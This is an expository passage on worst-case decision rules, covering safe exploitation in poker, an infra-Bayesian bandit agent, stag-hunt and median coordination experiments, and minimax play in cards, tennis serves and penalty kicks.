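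Ordinary rock, paper, scissors has no gifts, because every move does equally well against the uniform policy. A player who keeps to this standard of safety therefore has to play uniformly in every round, however obvious the opponent's habits are. Greenberg and Iocaine Powder had to take some risk to win anything from weak programs.

Ganzfried and Sandholm tested their methods in Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker with three cards and one round of betting. Players who risked their gifts earned significantly more than players who chose the equilibrium policy that did best against the opponent. Against strong opponents who changed their play, all the safe methods did significantly better than an unrestricted best reply.

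### Infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports what appears to be the first working version of an agent that follows the infra-Bayesian rule. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents in simple repeated choices between two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with some probability and otherwise nothing. They measured performance by regret. As a check, they gave the agent only ordinary probabilities, and its choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

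In the first real test, an unknown process resets the probabilities before every round. Arm 1 pays with a probability between 30 and 70 per cent, and arm 2 between 40 and 80 per cent. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent starts out certain of one pair of probabilities. If arm 1 is better in that pair, the agent always picks arm 1 and could average as little as 0.3.

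This is a weak test of the rule, because few Bayesians would start out so certain. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian who treated all the permitted probabilities as equally likely would also pick arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent also doesn't have the lowest possible worst-case regret. If the true probabilities are 70 per cent for arm 1 and 40 per cent for arm 2, always picking arm 2 gives a regret of 0.3 a round. Picking arm 1 three times in eight would keep the average regret below 0.19 whatever the probabilities were, but would reduce the guaranteed payoff from 0.4 to about 0.36.

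The second test includes a possible trap. One arm gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may also be safe or risky. In a risky world, the better arm has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000 on each pull. The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of disaster on each pull of the trapped arm. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky and plans for whichever kind of world is worse.

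| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

When nearly all worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does no better than a Bayesian with an accurate prior, but far better than one who is almost certain that the world is safe. When nearly all worlds are safe, its caution leads to a median regret of 39.6, which means that in the median run it pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. Harmless pulls never lead it to switch, just as the agent described earlier, whose set of probabilities runs from 0 to 100 per cent, never learns to bet.

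Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how common risky worlds are. Always pulling the higher-reward arm loses about 960 in a risky world, while always pulling the other loses 40 in a safe one. Ignoring what an agent could learn along the way, the cautious choice is better on average only if more than 4 per cent of worlds are risky. A Bayesian who thought the two kinds of world equally likely would therefore also start out cautious. The experiment includes a Bayesian who is confidently wrong, but not one who is unsure, so it mostly shows the danger of being overconfident about safety.

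Aryal and colleagues also ran Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the agent's policy and predicts its choice with a known accuracy. The agent took one box when the accuracy was above 55 per cent and both boxes when it was lower, which is the best policy at each level. It also found the best policies, some of which require randomising, in versions of Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

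In this test the agent already knows the payoffs and the accuracy, so it has nothing to learn and no unknown environments to guard against. It succeeds because it evaluates whole policies, which a Bayesian agent could also do.

All these problems are also stateless: the agent's choice in one round never changes the situation it faces in the next. A worst-case agent could be most useful where an early mistake closes off later options, but it could also be most timid there, and these experiments can't measure either effect. The agent handles only a small number of hypotheses and outcomes, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Aryal and colleagues say that work on multi-step problems is under way.

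## How people fare when they play safe against each other

A program follows the worst-case rule because someone wrote it that way, but researchers have to infer from people's choices whether they follow it. This is easiest in games where the safe choice differs from the one people would make if they trusted each other, such as the stag hunt. Economists have studied a larger version of the stag hunt in detail.

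### A stag hunt with fifteen hunters

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment. In each round, every student in a group of 14 to 16 chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. The students could not talk to each other, but the experimenters announced the lowest effort after each round.

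| Your effort | Lowest in the group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **4** | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **1** | – | – | $0.70 |

Effort 1 guarantees 70 cents, and each further unit of effort lowers the guarantee by 10 cents, so players who follow the worst-case rule choose 1. Everyone would be better off if they all chose 7. The game has an equilibrium at every level of effort, because once everyone has chosen the same effort, anyone who alone raises or lowers theirs by one unit loses 10 cents.

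In the first round, only 2 per cent of students followed the worst-case rule by choosing 1, while 31 per cent chose 7 (Crawford 1997, *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*). Within ten rounds, 72 per cent were choosing 1, and it was the most common choice in every group (Crawford 1991, *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*). When everyone in a group chooses 1, each student earns 70 cents per round instead of the $1.30 they would earn if everyone chose 7.

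The students understood the game. Some of the groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing. Every effort level guaranteed at least 80 cents, so the worst-case rule ranked them all equally, but a higher effort could only help. In the first round 84 per cent chose 7, rising to 96 per cent by the fifth. When the experimenters brought back the cost, 84 per cent of the students dropped to 1 within five rounds.

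### Why caution spreads in a large group

Raising your effort by one unit costs you 10 cents and brings you 20 cents if everyone else has chosen a higher effort than yours. It therefore increases your expected earnings only if you think there is more than a 50 per cent chance that they all have. With one partner, you only need to think that they will probably choose a higher effort. With 14 others who choose independently, each has to be more than 95 per cent likely to do so. If each is 90 per cent likely, all 14 will do so only 23 per cent of the time, so a student could trust every member of the group and still have good reason not to raise their own effort.

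One cautious player is also enough to lower everyone's earnings. Suppose 14 students choose 7 and one chooses 1. The cautious student gets 70 cents, 60 cents less than if she had chosen 7, and each of the others gets 10 cents instead of $1.30. If the others expect her to choose 1 again, their best reply is to choose 1 as well. A student who chose 7 could earn more than the guaranteed 70 cents only if nobody in the group went below 5.

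Crawford explains the decline with a model of learning. Players start with different guesses about what the others will do, and after each round they move part of the way towards the effort that would have been best, which in this game is the group's lowest effort. Suppose the first choices are spread evenly from 4 to 7, with an average of 5.5. If everyone moves halfway towards the lowest choice, the average falls to 4.75. Small differences in how people adjust then produce a new lowest choice, and the average falls again. So a group can reach the safest choice through repeated bad experience, even if nobody was especially suspicious at the start.

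This makes it hard to say why a particular student chose 1 in the tenth round. She may have thought the others were spiteful, disliked the risk of earning only 10 cents, or seen that the lowest effort in the previous round was 1 and chosen the best reply to it. First-round choices are more informative because nobody has experience of the group yet, and few students made the safest choice in that round.

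### The same students in pairs

Some of the students who had played the game in large groups later played it in pairs, with the same payments. When they changed partners every round, 37 per cent chose 7 at first, and efforts then changed with no clear trend. When they kept the same partner, 90 per cent reached 7 within seven rounds.

If you keep the same partner, you can gain by setting an example. Choosing 7 while your partner chooses 1 costs you 60 cents compared with playing safe, but if your partner then follows, one round of both choosing 7 makes up for the loss. If you change partners every round, someone else benefits from your example. A player following the worst-case rule would never set an example, because the partner might not respond.

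Other experimenters have found similar results with many related designs, according to Crawford, and small groups generally coordinate on higher efforts than large ones.

### When the safest choice is not the lowest

In the minimum-effort game, the worst-case rule and the learning process both lead to effort 1, so the results can't distinguish between them. A second set of experiments, reported in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, can do so. Payments in these experiments depended on the group's median effort, the middle one when efforts are put in order. In the main version, each member of a group of nine earned 60 cents plus 10 cents times the median, minus 5 cents times the square of the distance between their own effort and the median.

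If everyone chooses 7, each again earns $1.30. But the safest effort is now 3, which guarantees at least 50 cents. Someone who chooses 7 when the median is 1 loses $1.10.

Groups settled on whatever median they had produced in the first round, which was usually below 7, and did not drift towards 3. Crawford's model predicts this, because the median of a varied set of choices is about as likely to be above the average as below it, so moving towards the median doesn't tend to raise or lower effort. The collapse in the minimum-effort game therefore seems to happen because one low choice affects everyone, rather than because players are generally drawn to the security level.

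Safety may still have influenced people's first choices. Only 15 per cent chose 7 in the first round of the main version. In another version, players earned nothing unless they matched the median exactly, so no effort was safer than any other, and 52 per cent chose 7. However, expected-utility maximisers who thought every median equally likely would also have chosen differently in the two versions. They would choose 4 in the main version, to stay close to the median on average, and 7 in the other, because it offers the largest prize.

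Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) later auctioned the nine places in the main version among 18 people before each round. A worst-case player would have bid no more than the guaranteed 50 cents. In all eight groups, bidding raised the price so high that players could recover it only if everyone chose 7, and they all settled on 7 within three to five rounds. The six groups that had played without an auction had each settled on a lower number.

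The price worked as a signal. When the median is 6, nobody can earn more than $1.20, so someone who pays more than that for a place presumably expects a median of 7 and intends to choose 7. Players who drew this conclusion were reasoning about what the others wanted, which players following the worst-case rule don't do. But they kept little of the gain because a price above $1.20 left a profit of less than 10 cents a round.

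### Jokers and number cards

In a two-player zero-sum game, the worst-case policy is also an equilibrium policy, so researchers can't use such games to find out whether people prefer one to the other. But they can test whether people randomise as both theories recommend.

In *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games*, O'Neill (1987) used a game in which each player shows an ace, a two, a three or a joker. The first player wins if both show jokers or if they show different number cards, and otherwise the second player wins. Each player's worst-case policy is to show the joker 40 per cent of the time and each number card 20 per cent of the time. This guarantees the first player an average of 40 per cent of the rounds and the second player 60 per cent. Twenty-five pairs played 105 rounds each, for five cents a round.

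On average, the players' choices and shares of wins were almost exactly what the worst-case policies would produce, but individuals differed from each other more than they would under those policies. Brown and Rosenthal (1990) reanalysed the data in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* and found strong evidence that players' choices depended on earlier rounds. Several players responded to their opponent's past moves, which would be pointless against an opponent randomising properly. Brown and Rosenthal take this as evidence that the players didn't believe their opponents were following the worst-case policy. They also found no sign that players moved closer to that policy with practice.

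An unbalanced player may lose little if the opponent doesn't take advantage. In one pair, the second player showed the joker in 72 per cent of the 105 rounds. If the second player hadn't reacted, the first could have won about 76 rounds by always showing the joker too. Instead, the first player showed it only a third of the time and won 44 rounds, close to the 42 that the worst-case policy guarantees on average. The second player, though very predictable, still won 58 per cent of the rounds.

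### Tennis serves

These figures come from *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), in which Walker and Wooders tested the card players' data alongside data from professional tennis. They suspected that subjects in such experiments know the rules but haven't had time to become good at the game, whereas professionals have spent their lives practising theirs.

"Minimax Play at Wimbledon" treats each first serve in tennis as a zero-sum game in which the server aims left or right and the receiver guesses which way to lean. Its example shows the server's chance of winning the point, using invented numbers that resemble the real averages.

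| Server's chance of winning | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve left** | 58% | 79% |
| **Serve right** | 73% | 49% |

The server's worst-case policy is to serve left 53 per cent of the time, which wins 65 per cent of points. The receiver's is to lean left two thirds of the time, which makes serves in either direction win equally often.

Walker and Wooders looked for this equality in 3,026 first serves from ten important men's matches played between 1974 and 1997. They grouped the serves by match, server and the side of the court he served from, which gave 40 groups. Servers won 64 per cent of points when they served left and 65 per cent when they served right. The difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in only one group, though chance alone would produce about two. In the card experiment, the same test found significant differences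 for 10 of the 50 players.

Tennis players could reach equal win rates on left and right serves just by noticing what has been working, without thinking about worst cases. If serving left starts to win more often, the server will do it more and the receiver will lean left more, until the advantage disappears.

However, the players tended to switch direction more often than someone choosing at random would, which an attentive receiver could exploit. If the next serve in the example has only a 40 per cent chance of going left, leaning right reduces the server's chance of winning from 65 to 61 per cent. The card players were even less random. Of the 50, 15 failed a test of randomness that two or three would fail by chance, and 13 of those 15 switched too often.

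### Larger samples and pressure

Ten matches may be too few to detect real differences. Walker and Wooders calculate that if receivers in their example leaned left only half the time, left serves would win 68.5 per cent of points and right serves 61 per cent. Their test on all 40 sets together would still miss that difference 42 per cent of the time. *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?* adds women's and junior matches. The players pass all the 2001 tests, but the paper argues that the test of equal win rates may be too weak, and that players' serves may depend on their earlier serves and on how well those worked. *Randomization and serial dependence in professional tennis matches* (Spiliopoulos, 2018) describes a long-standing debate over whether professionals' serves depend on earlier ones.

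*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) reports that a much larger analysis, of half a million serves, rejected equal win rates across serve directions for women and for lower-ranked men, but not for the best men. It then challenges the result for the best men, using data on ten leading servers from 2010 to 2015. It counts serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third option and separates points on which the server is under pressure from the rest. If players follow the simple worst-case model on every point, all three kinds of serve should win equally often, and players should use each as often under pressure as at other times. The pooled data for the ten players clearly contradict this. Most of the evidence against the model disappears if the points are not separated by pressure.

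Averages can hide a pattern. In the 1980 Wimbledon final, about half of John McEnroe's serves from the left side of the court went to Björn Borg's forehand. At 30–40, when losing the point would have cost McEnroe the game, only 20 per cent did. A receiver who knew only the overall average would have thought McEnroe unpredictable.

Such patterns aren't necessarily mistakes. When John Isner served from the same side on ordinary points, he won 72 per cent with wide serves and 65 per cent with serves down the middle, but he used the wide serve less. He used it more under pressure. He may have been saving it, since opponents who saw it more often might have learned to return it. The simple model assumes that a serve works equally well however often the receiver has seen it. Other economists, however, model a whole match with three serve directions and conclude that most elite players, including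 Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic, could significantly increase their chances of winning by exploiting the differences in win rates.

### Penalty kicks and the return to the laboratory

A penalty kick in football is a similar game, in which the kicker chooses where to aim and the goalkeeper chooses which way to dive. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose in 2002 and Palacios-Huerta in 2003 found no significant differences in success rate between the players' options. A kicker rarely faces the same goalkeeper often enough for a useful test, so Chiappori and colleagues combined kicks from different matches, assuming that goalkeepers are alike. According to *Minimax Under Pressure*, they claimed only that their data did not contradict the theory, though others often cite the study as positive evidence for it.

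Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in 2008 that professional footballers also follow worst-case policies in laboratory games. Later experimenters tested world-class poker players and American professional footballers, among others, and found that their choices were generally not close to those policies. They thought the most likely explanation was that professionals can't transfer their skill at randomising from a familiar game to an unfamiliar one. A footballer may therefore randomise his penalties well because he has taken many, without having any general rule for dealing with opponents.
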